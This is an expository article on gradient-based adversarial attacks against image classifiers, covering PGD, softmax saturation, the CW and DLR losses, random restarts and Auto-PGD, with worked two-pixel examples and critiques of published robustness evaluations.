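# Exploration, exploitation and noise in gradient-based adversarial attacks

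## What is a gradient-based attack, and what would it mean for one to explore?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With images, the change can be too small for a person to see. A gradient-based attack finds such inputs by computing how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel, shifting every pixel a little in the direction that raises the error, and repeating. According to *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), this is the most studied kind of attack on classifiers.

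Some researchers run these attacks because they worry about real adversaries. Others use them to measure how a model behaves at its worst. Random testing is a poor substitute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. But attacks can err too, though only by making a model look more robust than it is, which happens when the search stops before it reaches a misclassified input. Researchers are therefore interested in widening the search, sometimes by adding random noise.

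### From a picture to a loss

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, written z, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Suppose a model sorts pictures into cats, dogs and frogs, and for a certain picture of a cat its logits are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities p that sum to one:

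p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for frog.

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class. For the cat picture it is 0.408. It would be 0.01 if the model gave the cat a probability of 0.99, and 2.30 at a probability of 0.1. A high loss therefore tends to go with a wrong answer, but there are exceptions. With three classes, the model can correctly predict cat at a probability of 0.40 (if dog and frog have 0.30 each) and wrongly predict dog when cat has 0.49 (if dog has 0.50), even though the loss is lower in the second case. The attacker cares about the prediction but increases the loss because the loss has a usable gradient.

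### The attack as a constrained search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem its usual form. For a picture x with label y, find the change δ that solves

max L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on that change. An ε of 4/255 lets each pixel change by up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the allowed images fill a small box around the original.

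The box is a convention. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats imperfectly, but argue that a model that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) object more bluntly that an intruder who can edit the pixels on their way to the model might as well edit the prediction. That is a reason to doubt the box as a description of real attacks, but it matters much less when the aim is to measure a model.

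In an untargeted attack, any wrong class counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class beforehand, such as frog, and raises that class's probability.

Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. This is the realistic situation in many settings, according to *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on query-efficient optimisation that uses black-box attacks as one of its two test tasks. Such an attacker may run the gradient attack on a surrogate model they can inspect and hope that the result fools the target too. White-box access is the norm for measuring robustness, since Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should withstand an adversary who knows how it works.

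### Where the gradient comes from

The Jacobian of the outputs is a table with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that class's logit changes with that pixel. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) derives it from a first-order expansion, in which a small enough change to the image shifts a logit by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its entry in that logit's row.

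Let the cat picture have just two pixels, both at 0.5, and let the Jacobian be as follows.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 4 |
| Dog | 10 | 3 |
| Frog | −10 | −6 |

Brightening pixel 1 by 0.01 raises the dog logit by 0.10 and lowers the frog logit by the same amount. We assume this model is linear to keep the arithmetic simple, so the table is the same for every picture. In a real network, the table varies from picture to picture. We can compute it layer by layer with the chain rule. For ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for any negative input, *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that each entry is a sum over all the active paths from the entry's pixel to its output.

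The chain rule also connects the Jacobian to the loss. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the true class's logit is p_y − 1, and with respect to any other logit it is that class's probability p_i. Multiplying each row of the Jacobian by its derivative and adding up gives the formula in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*:

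∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

For the cat picture, the weights are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. The gradient for pixel 1 is −0.335 × 2 + 0.245 × 10 − 0.090 × 10 = 0.88, and for pixel 2 it is −0.335 × 4 + 0.245 × 3 − 0.090 × 6 = −1.15. The loss therefore rises if pixel 1 brightens and pixel 2 darkens.

The rows come from the network and the weights come from the softmax. A change made only to the outputs, such as noise on the logits, can therefore alter the weights but not the rows at that picture.

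### The update, term by term

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack. Its name refers to descent on the negative of the loss, which is the same thing as climbing the loss. Each step is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes at the current picture x_t. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. The step size α sets how far each pixel moves. The projection Π moves the picture to the nearest allowed one. For a box, this means clipping every pixel that is more than ε from its original value. Implementations also keep pixels between 0 and 1. The first picture x_0 is either the original or a random point in the box.

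*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the sign step, which ignores the size of the slope, from a linear model. If the output is a weighted sum of pixels and no pixel may move by more than ε, the best way to increase the output is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Many tiny changes add up. With 3,072 inputs (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), weights all of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.03, the output moves by 0.92. Choosing the signs at random would typically move it by about 0.017.

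For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, a single step of this kind is exactly optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at an ε of 0.25. With more than two classes, the step is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, because usually no single change lines up with the weights of every class. For deep networks, taking the sign of the gradient works but is largely a convention, as Mucsányi and colleagues report that the raw gradient does about as well.

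Now run PGD on the two-pixel cat, starting from the original picture, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06.

| | Pixels | Logits (cat, dog, frog) | Probability of cat | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.50, 0.50) | 2.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.665 | 0.408 | (0.88, −1.15) |
| After step 1 | (0.56, 0.44) | 1.88, 1.42, −0.24 | 0.571 | 0.560 | (2.06, −1.05) |
| After step 2 | (0.60, 0.40) | 1.80, 1.70, −0.40 | 0.496 | 0.701 | (2.93, −1.00) |

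Step 2 would have reached (0.62, 0.38), but the projection moved it back to the corner of the box. The signs of the gradient have not changed, so every further step leaves the box from that corner and the projection returns it there. The loss has gone up by more than two thirds, but the model still classifies the picture as a cat, by a margin of 0.1.

### Exploitation and exploration

Exploitation in a search like this means continuing to climb from the best point found so far. Exploration means spending some of the effort on other regions of the box, even where the loss is currently lower. The run in the table only exploits, and it misses the neighbouring corner where both pixels are darker, (0.40, 0.40). The frog logit there is 1.6 and the cat logit is 1.4, so the model classifies the picture as a frog.

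PGD went the other way because dog was the more likely mistake at the original picture. For each unit increase in pixel 1, the dog logit rises by 8 relative to cat, and the frog logit falls by 12. Weighted by the probabilities of dog and frog, these effects are 1.96 upward and 1.08 downward, so PGD brightened pixel 1 and kept moving toward dog, which it could never quite reach.

Several changes would have made the attack succeed. From a starting point of (0.42, 0.47), both slopes are negative, and one step leads to (0.40, 0.41), where frog outscores cat by 1.54 to 1.44. An attack that targets the frog class succeeds from the original picture in two steps. If the attacker draws the starting point at random, about 35% of draws lead to the frog corner. This exploration helps because the attack then exploits the gradient by climbing from the random start. Sampling random pictures from the box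 without climbing hits a misclassified one only once in 240 draws.

Unguided noise is even less effective in higher dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues note that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so on average it doesn't move the input up the gradient.

Papers differ somewhat in how they use "exploration" and "exploitation". Croce and Hein use the words in the sense just given, as their variant of PGD surveys the allowed region with large steps before it narrows to a local search. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) add noise to the outputs so that the attack will "explore different gradient directions". This is close to Croce and Hein's sense but concerns directions rather than regions. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and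 Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) instead uses "exploration" to mean how well an adversarial example carries over to other models. That is a separate property, because an attack can search the whole box and still produce pictures that fool only the model it ran on.

Experiments by Mądry and colleagues give serious reason to expect little from exploration. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at maxima that lay far apart, yet their loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD does. But they examined their own models, and they compared losses, which can be close even when the classifications differ. In the two-pixel example, the two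 corners have losses of 0.70 and 0.88, and the model is right at one and wrong at the other.

### What a failed attack proves

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change for a network of realistic size, so researchers report the share that survives a particular attack. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that this figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies, is a lower bound on what the best possible attack would achieve.

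The two-pixel model shows this asymmetry. When ε is reduced to 0.08, the box contains no misclassified pictures. PGD climbs to the corner (0.58, 0.42) and stays there, as it did at its corner when ε was 0.1. It fails at 0.08 because the model is robust and at 0.1 because the search is poor, but we can't tell these causes apart from how the run behaves.

One successful attack is enough to show that a model fails on an image, so results from different attacks can be combined image by image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argues for counting an image as broken if any attack in the set breaks it, before averaging over images. Suppose one attack fools the model on half the images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Reporting only the higher of the two error rates would give 50%, even though the model fails on every image.

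Papers have often overstated how robust their models are. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, where the gradients are useless to the attacker. Croce and Hein later re-tested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers with a set of four attacks. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. Their attacks differed from plain PGD in their loss functions and step sizes, and one used no gradients, so the drops cannot all be attributed to exploration.

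The severity of the problem also varies. Doldo and colleagues find that PGD typically fools an undefended classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, within three steps, so a wider search would add nothing. Even on ImageNet models trained to resist attack, plain PGD usually gives a robust accuracy within 1% of that obtained by a set of attacks that needs much more computation. The large errors come from particular models, and from particular images on which the climb in loss ends too soon.

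## Why does gradient ascent stop where the loss barely changes?

In the two-pixel example, PGD stopped at a corner of the box because no small change there could raise the loss. A run can also level off because rounding has destroyed the gradient, because the softmax is pushing the picture toward too many classes at once, or because the network's outputs are flat or jagged around the picture. The loss curve can look much the same in every case, but the remedies differ. For instance, a new loss function can restore a gradient lost to rounding but may not move a true maximum.

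### Very large logits

Substituting the softmax into −log p_y gives

L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_i is p_i, and the first term contributes −1 for the true class. This is where the weights p_y − 1 and p_i in the gradient come from. Since the probabilities sum to one, 1 − p_y is the total probability of the wrong classes, and we can regroup the gradient as

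∇L = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Each wrong class adds a term to the gradient that moves the picture in the direction that closes the gap between that class and the true class, weighted by the wrong class's probability. A very confident model gives every wrong class a tiny probability, so the whole gradient is tiny. Its small size alone doesn't harm PGD, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component.

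The harm comes from rounding. Attacks typically run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, so the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds the largest wrong-class logit by g. Standard code subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating, so the softmax divides by 1 + exp(−g), plus smaller terms for the other classes. Once g exceeds about 17, that sum rounds to 1. The computed p_y is then exactly 1, so the weight p_y − 1 on the true class's logit is exactly zero.

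The wrong classes keep their weights up to a much larger gap, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent positive numbers as small as 10⁻⁴⁵. Their weights become zero only at a gap of about 104, or 87 on hardware that treats the very smallest numbers as zero. For gaps between 17 and roughly 100, the computed gradient is therefore nonzero but wrong. A step along it raises the logits of the wrong classes without accounting for the change in the true class's logit.

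We can see this by multiplying all the logits of the two-pixel model by a constant, which changes none of its predictions. The table shows the sign of the gradient for each pixel at the original picture.

| Factor | Gap between cat and dog | Exact signs | Signs in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (+, −) | (+, −) |
| 10 | 10 | (+, −) | (+, −) |
| 20 | 20 | (+, −) | (+, +) |
| 110 | 110 | (+, −) | (0, 0) |

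At a factor of 20, the second pixel moves the wrong way. Brightening it raises the dog logit, but it raises the cat logit more. The attack recovers here because the first pixel still moves correctly, and one step narrows the gap to 11.6, where the missing term returns. In a picture made mostly of pixels like the second, the same error would widen the gap. At a factor of 110, PGD never changes the original picture. Adding up the wrong classes' probabilities, instead of subtracting 1 from p_y, would avoid the error at a factor of 20 but not the one at 110.

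Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that taking the sign cannot recover a gradient that has rounded to zero. They put the limit for single precision at about 10⁻⁸, but that figure is closer to the rounding error of numbers near 1. A gradient can be far smaller than that and still have the right sign.

Their analysis concerns targeted attacks, which lower −log p_c for a chosen class c. If the model is confident in the true class, the weights are close to 1 on the true logit and −1 on the target's, so the attack starts at full strength. The gradient fades only once the model is confident in the target, when the attack has already succeeded. A targeted cross-entropy attack can therefore make progress on an image where the untargeted version is stuck.

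Croce and Hein measured how badly saturation can distort an evaluation. They took a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues whose cross-entropy gradient was zero in almost every pixel, divided its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran 100 steps of PGD on each version. Dividing the logits alone made the estimate of the model's robustness much more accurate. On the published model, their own variant of PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while their full set of four attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

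### Very small logits

A model's predictions can also mislead the attack when their confidence is too low. Suppose a model with ten classes has a logit of 0.010 for the true class, 0.009 for the nearest wrong class, and 0 for each of the other eight. Multiplying all ten logits by 1,000 greatly changes the probabilities but not the predicted class.

| | Original logits | Logits × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
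| Probability of the true class | 0.101 | 0.731 |
| Probability of the nearest wrong class | 0.101 | 0.269 |
| Probability of the other eight together | 0.798 | 0.0003 |
| Nearest class's share of the push | 11% | 99.9% |

With the original logits, the eight distant classes together have eight times as much influence on the gradient as the only class the attack can reach. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one unit raises the nearest class by 0.002 relative to the true class and lowers each of the other eight by 0.001. The slope of the loss with respect to that pixel's brightness is 0.1 × 0.002 − 0.8 × 0.001 = −0.0006, so PGD darkens the pixel. After rescaling, the slope is 0.269 × 2 − 0.0003 × 1, or about 0.54, so PGD brightens it.

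Brightening sixteen such pixels by 8/255 each would close the gap of 0.001 and make the model misclassify the image. Darkening them raises the loss at every step but moves the image further from being misclassified, because that gap doubles and the other eight classes still trail by more than 0.009.

Schwinn and colleagues found two models of this kind among 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, one by Jin and Rinard and one by Pang and colleagues. Neither gave any class a probability above 0.51, whereas the highest probability from each of the other models was close to 1. When Schwinn and colleagues rescaled the Jin and Rinard model's logits to a fixed range before the softmax, which is one part of their Jitter loss, the model's accuracy under a cross-entropy attack fell from 52.34% to 18.29%.

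One explanation for the failure is that the loss may change only slightly from one step to the next. This can't fully explain why an attack fails if it uses only the sign of each gradient component, because a small slope then gives as large a step as a steep one. A better candidate is that the gradient's push is spread over distant classes, which can reverse the signs.

### Two losses that leave out the softmax

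The Carlini-Wagner loss, or CW loss, is the gap between the best wrong class and the true class:

CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The CW loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient is ∇z_k − ∇z_y, where k is the nearest wrong class, so the weights on the logit gradients are always 1 and −1. The gradient contains no small probability that could round to zero, and k is the only wrong class that contributes to it, however close together the logits are. For the cat model with logits multiplied by 110, the CW gradient is (880, −110), and both signs are correct.

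Croce and Hein object that the CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so a model with extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient. They proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss, which divides the gap by another gap:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture, DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. It stays at −0.5 if we multiply all the logits by 110 or add 7 to each. For a correctly classified picture, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and it rises toward 0 as the second-largest logit approaches the largest while the third-largest stays well below them.

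Schwinn and colleagues ran the same variant of PGD with each loss on all 19 models. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of five of these models under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Model | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues (very large logits) | 19.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Jin and Rinard (very small logits) | 52.33 | 47.78 | 21.33 |
| Pang and colleagues (very small logits) | 61.62 | 55.44 | 56.28 |
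| Wong and colleagues | 45.83 | 45.95 | 47.05 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 51.77 | 52.27 | 53.09 |

The CW and DLR losses both reveal almost all of the vulnerability of the model with very large logits, but neither is best on every model. CW beat DLR on 16 of the 19 models, though never by more than about one point, and lost by 26 points on the Jin and Rinard model. Cross-entropy beat both on four models whose logits did not cause it problems. Croce and Hein found a similar pattern across 43 models, with an average accuracy under attack of 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for CW and 48.53% for DLR. On individual models, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

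The Jin and Rinard result is odd if small logits are the only problem. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of the CW gradient, so CW should have worked despite small logits, yet it barely improved on cross-entropy. One possible reason is that CW steers the attack toward the nearest class even if the attack can't reach it. This happens with the two-pixel cat, where the attack can reach frog but dog is nearer.

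Fixation on the nearest class may also explain why a CW attack failed in *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models against attacks while deliberately swapping some training labels for those of a neighbouring class. One model was 56.27% accurate under a CW attack but only 46.59% accurate under Croce and Hein's set of attacks. The swapped labels had narrowed the gap between the top two logits, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the gradient vanishes when the CW loss is close to zero.

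But a small gap between logits does not imply a small slope, because the CW gradient depends on how fast the logits change, not on how far apart they are. The printed formula also cuts the loss off at zero, which would make it flat for every correctly classified picture, whatever its gap. That looks like a misprint. It seems at least as likely that the swapped labels kept one neighbouring class permanently in second place, so CW moved towards it even when another class was easier to reach.

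DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit. It also did worse than cross-entropy in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomised models, whose output for the same picture varies from run to run. A narrow misclassification on one run may disappear on the next, so it helps to keep lowering the true class's probability, as cross-entropy does. Changing the loss also cannot fix a misleading Jacobian.

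### Flat and jagged surfaces

The loss can be flat because the softmax is saturated or because the network's logits barely change with the input. A saturated softmax can hide an adversarial example that exists, but if the logits barely change, there may be no adversarial example to find. Suppose a linear model has 3,072 input pixels, and the gap between two logits has a slope of 0.001 at every pixel. With an ε of 0.03, an attacker can change that gap by at most about 0.09. If the gap is 1, no attack can close it, and the model is robust because it is flat.

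A jagged surface also misleads the attack because the local slope often points against the overall trend. For example, if the loss in a single pixel x is x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the ripple never shifts the loss by more than 0.01, and the overall trend is upward. But the slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which is negative for 47% of values of x. If PGD lands at unrelated points of the ripple, 53% of its steps go up the trend and 47% go down it, so a hundred steps make about as much progress as six steps that all go up.

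Croce and Hein encountered an extreme case, a defence by Xiao and colleagues whose output jumps abruptly as the picture changes. Their cross-entropy attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 39.99%, and a targeted version of DLR reduced it to 32.34%. Square Attack, which alters random squares of pixels and uses no gradient, reduced it to 20.44%. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

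*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* describes a loss surface that appears to be both flat and jagged. The researchers trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning and compared them with ordinary ones trained on cross-entropy. In the reinforcement learning setup, the model guesses a class and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Half of the guesses during training were random.

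The main attack limited the Euclidean length of the change to 7.0 and took 250 steps of length 0.3, using the gradient itself rather than only the signs of its values. This limit is large, allowing an average change of about 0.13 in each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values. Under this attack, a six-layer network was 55.77% accurate after reinforcement learning and 5.00% accurate after ordinary training. In the ordinarily trained model, the gradients at consecutive steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. In the model trained by reinforcement learning, the cosine fell to about −0.2, so consecutive steps partly undid each other, and the gradient was about a sixth as long.

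The paper turns these observations into two bounds on PGD's progress. Let g_t be the gradient at step t, α the step length, and M a constant that limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. One step raises the loss by at most α‖g_t‖, the slope times the distance, plus Mα²/2 for curvature. Adding up τ steps gives

L(x_τ) − L(x_0) ≤ α Σ_t ‖g_t‖ + Mα²τ/2

so smaller gradients give a lower ceiling on the loss. The second bound concerns the distance R between the final picture and the original. If the steps have lengths ℓ_t and the angle between steps i and j is θ_ij, then

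R² = Σ_t ℓ_t² + 2 Σ_{i<j} ℓ_i ℓ_j cos θ_ij

The gap between the true class and its nearest rival can shrink by at most a constant times R. Steps of length 0.3 reach the limit of 7.0 by the 24th step if they all point the same way. If they are all at right angles to one another, 250 of them end only 4.7 from the start, and if each step reverses the one before, the attack ends where it began.

Both bounds are correct, but they are too loose to show that an attack must fail. With a gradient length of about 0.1, the first term alone allows the loss to rise by 0.3 × 250 × 0.1 = 7.5. In a model with ten classes, any loss above 2.30 guarantees a misclassification, because the true class then has a probability below one tenth. The bounds also apply only to a single path, so another path might still succeed.

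The accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning fell to 8.29% when the researchers tested it on adversarial pictures made on the ordinary model. These pictures were within the same limit, so the figure near 56% reflects a search that failed to find them. Under PGD with sign steps and an ε of 8/255, accuracy was 13.35% for the ordinary model and 15.76% for the other, and the two never differed by more than 4 points at any budget tested. The researchers attribute this small gap to the sign operation, which discards differences in gradient size between pixels.

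The two models also performed similarly under Croce and Hein's variant of PGD, where the ordinary model kept 15.42% and the other kept 16.71%. The ordinary model should have kept less under this stronger attack than under plain PGD, where it kept 5.00%. The paper gives a limit of 7.0 for both attacks, so the stated limits do not explain this discrepancy. Comparing the two models is still informative because both faced the same attack.

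The main attack may also have been weak in general. It left an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a deeper standard network, with 46.08% accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the architecture, but undefended networks usually fail within a few steps, as Doldo and colleagues found on ImageNet, so the search may have stalled on this network too.

### True maxima and corners

PGD sometimes stops because it has reached a local maximum within the box. A picture at a corner of the box is a local maximum if the slope at every pixel points out of the box. The two-pixel cat at (0.60, 0.40) meets this condition with slopes of 2.93 and −1.00, so moving either pixel back into the box would lower the loss. A run that stops with a large gradient like this one has stalled for a different reason from a run whose gradient has rounded to zero.

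For a linear model, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the picture, so its highest value in the box occurs at a corner. A box with 3,072 pixels has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and several of them can be local maxima. In the two-pixel model, two of the four corners are local maxima, one toward dog and one toward frog.

Changing the loss doesn't help here. The CW slopes are 8 and −1 as long as dog is the nearest wrong class, so ascent on CW goes straight to the dog corner. Ascent on DLR first brightens both pixels, which puts frog further behind, then darkens the second pixel and ends at the same corner after six steps.

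Mądry and colleagues used their 100,000 random starts to test how much higher the other maxima are in real networks, running them on five images from each dataset until the loss levelled off. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the box. On the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the changes pointed against the gradient at the original picture, so a run starting there would have first moved away from those maxima. Yet the final losses clustered tightly in both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

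Similar final losses across runs are weak evidence that the runs have found the highest maximum and that there is little to gain from looking for others. On a saturated model, every run that starts where the gradient has rounded to zero would finish with a loss of zero, so the final losses would agree even more closely. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima might exist and argue only that gradient-based methods would struggle to find them.

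Croce and Hein's tests on Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST model support this. The model's accuracy was 90.57% under their gradient attack with cross-entropy loss but 88.56% under Square Attack, so the gradient attack had missed some images that the model misclassifies. The conjecture held up better on the CIFAR-10 model, where accuracy was 44.75% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 44.04% under all four attacks together.

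Mądry and colleagues' result does not hold for models with masked gradients. One CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, but 0.00% when the same method used a targeted DLR loss. The finding is best read as evidence about models like Mądry and colleagues' own, where adversarial training has left the gradients usable.

Their experiment also measures success by the final loss, and Durgule (2026) questions that measure in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, and recorded every step of 20-step PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. Two of the networks were trained against attacks, one with an ε of 0.1 and the other with an ε of 0.2. Their average final losses were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.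 Durgule concludes that the average loss does not reliably distinguish strong models from weak ones.

The numbers do not support that conclusion, because the losses are for a budget of ε = 0.1 and those accuracies are for ε = 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses went with similar accuracies. Showing that the loss is misleading would require comparing the losses at 0.2, where the accuracies diverge.

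Another of his measurements compares the two networks at an ε of 0.1, where they were about equally robust. At the first step of the attack, the cosine between consecutive gradients averaged 0.758 in the first network and 0.198 in the second. This weakens the case for treating unstable gradient directions, such as those in the models trained by reinforcement learning, as a sign of either robustness or a stalled attack.

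## How far do restarts, step sizes and better starting points go?

When PGD has reached a corner of the box where the model still classifies the input correctly, more steps of the same kind won't help, and the attack has to search another part of the box. It can do this without adding noise to any gradient step, for example by restarting from another point, taking longer steps or targeting a different class.

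### Random restarts

A restart runs the attack again from a new random point and keeps the best result. If one run fools the model on a given image with probability q, the chance that at least one of r independent runs does so is

1 − (1 − q)^r

For the two-pixel cat, q is about 0.35, so at least one of five runs succeeds 88% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 99% of the time. An image with a q of 0.0003 needs 10,000 runs to reach 95%. A test set usually contains images of both kinds, so the first few restarts bring most of the gain, and the remaining images need many more.

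That tail can make up most of the test set. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training a model to give similar logits to pairs of images, and reported that pairing each image with its adversarial version raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested this method and two others from the first paper that need less computation. Clean logit pairing pairs ordinary images with each other, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table shows accuracy under attack on MNIST, in percent, with ε at 76.5 of the 255 brightness steps.

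| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one run | 200 steps of 50, one run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

Restarts account for only part of the collapse. More and longer steps lowered clean logit pairing's accuracy under attack by 33 points before any restart, and restarts lowered it by another 25. On CIFAR-10, the change of steps caused most of the drop, lowering logit squeezing from 27.0% to 7.0%, and 100 restarts brought it down to 1.7%. The length and number of steps changed together, so these results don't show which mattered more.

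Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on single images for the model with clean logit pairing. On some images, only a good starting point led to a loss above 2.30, which guarantees misclassification when there are ten classes. Runs on these images can end at very different losses, unlike the runs on Mądry and colleagues' models.

Ten thousand runs of 200 steps take two million gradients per image, and the same computation could instead go into fewer, longer runs. If one run succeeds with probability q, two independent runs succeed with probability 2q − q². Doubling the length of a single run is better only if it raises the success probability above that, which for a q of 0.35 means above about 0.58. This is possible only if the loss is still rising when the shorter run ends. Croce and Hein found that the loss for PGD with a fixed step size levels off after a few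 steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps don't lead to better results. For plain PGD, extra computation is therefore usually better used for restarts than for longer runs.

### Auto-PGD

A fixed step size is a compromise, because long steps cross the box quickly but overshoot nearby maxima, while short steps settle into the nearest maximum. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to start with long steps and shorten them when progress slows, so the user chooses only the number of steps.

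The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the box. Each update first takes an ordinary PGD step of size η to a provisional point u. While η is 2ε, this sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, so u is normally a corner. The attack then combines the move to u with momentum from its previous move:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + 0.75 (u − x_t) + 0.25 (x_t − x_{t−1}) )

With a budget of 100 steps, the attack reviews its progress at checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

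- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The condition on the highest loss detects cycles. A run that repeatedly makes three small gains and then loses them all in one large fall raises the loss on 75% of its steps without making overall progress.

After halving η, the attack returns to the picture with the highest loss so far, because short steps can search only a small neighbourhood and the one around that picture is the most promising. If the attack halves η at each of the first seven checkpoints, η falls from 2ε to ε/64.

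Croce and Hein designed this schedule to move gradually from exploration to exploitation, so the first checkpoint comes late and the later ones are closer together. The schedule also lengthens with the total number of steps. In their tests, a run with more steps raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher loss by the end, because it explored for longer.

But long steps alone don't guarantee exploration. On the two-pixel cat, Auto-PGD jumps from the original picture straight to the dog corner, where the projection cancels every further step, no matter how long. Long steps lead to new regions only if the signs of the gradient change from place to place.

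Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. They ran every attack on 43 models with five restarts of 100 steps. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with the DLR loss. It lowered average robust accuracy by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.9 points more, respectively, than the PGD version that was most often the strongest.

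With the CW and DLR losses, plain PGD won by more than a point only on models where its best step size was 2ε. On most other models, this step size did much worse than shorter ones. Croce and Hein suspect that the exceptions have misleading gradients, so PGD with such long steps works as an "informed random search". If so, shortening the steps on these models is a mistake, because following the gradient more closely gains little.

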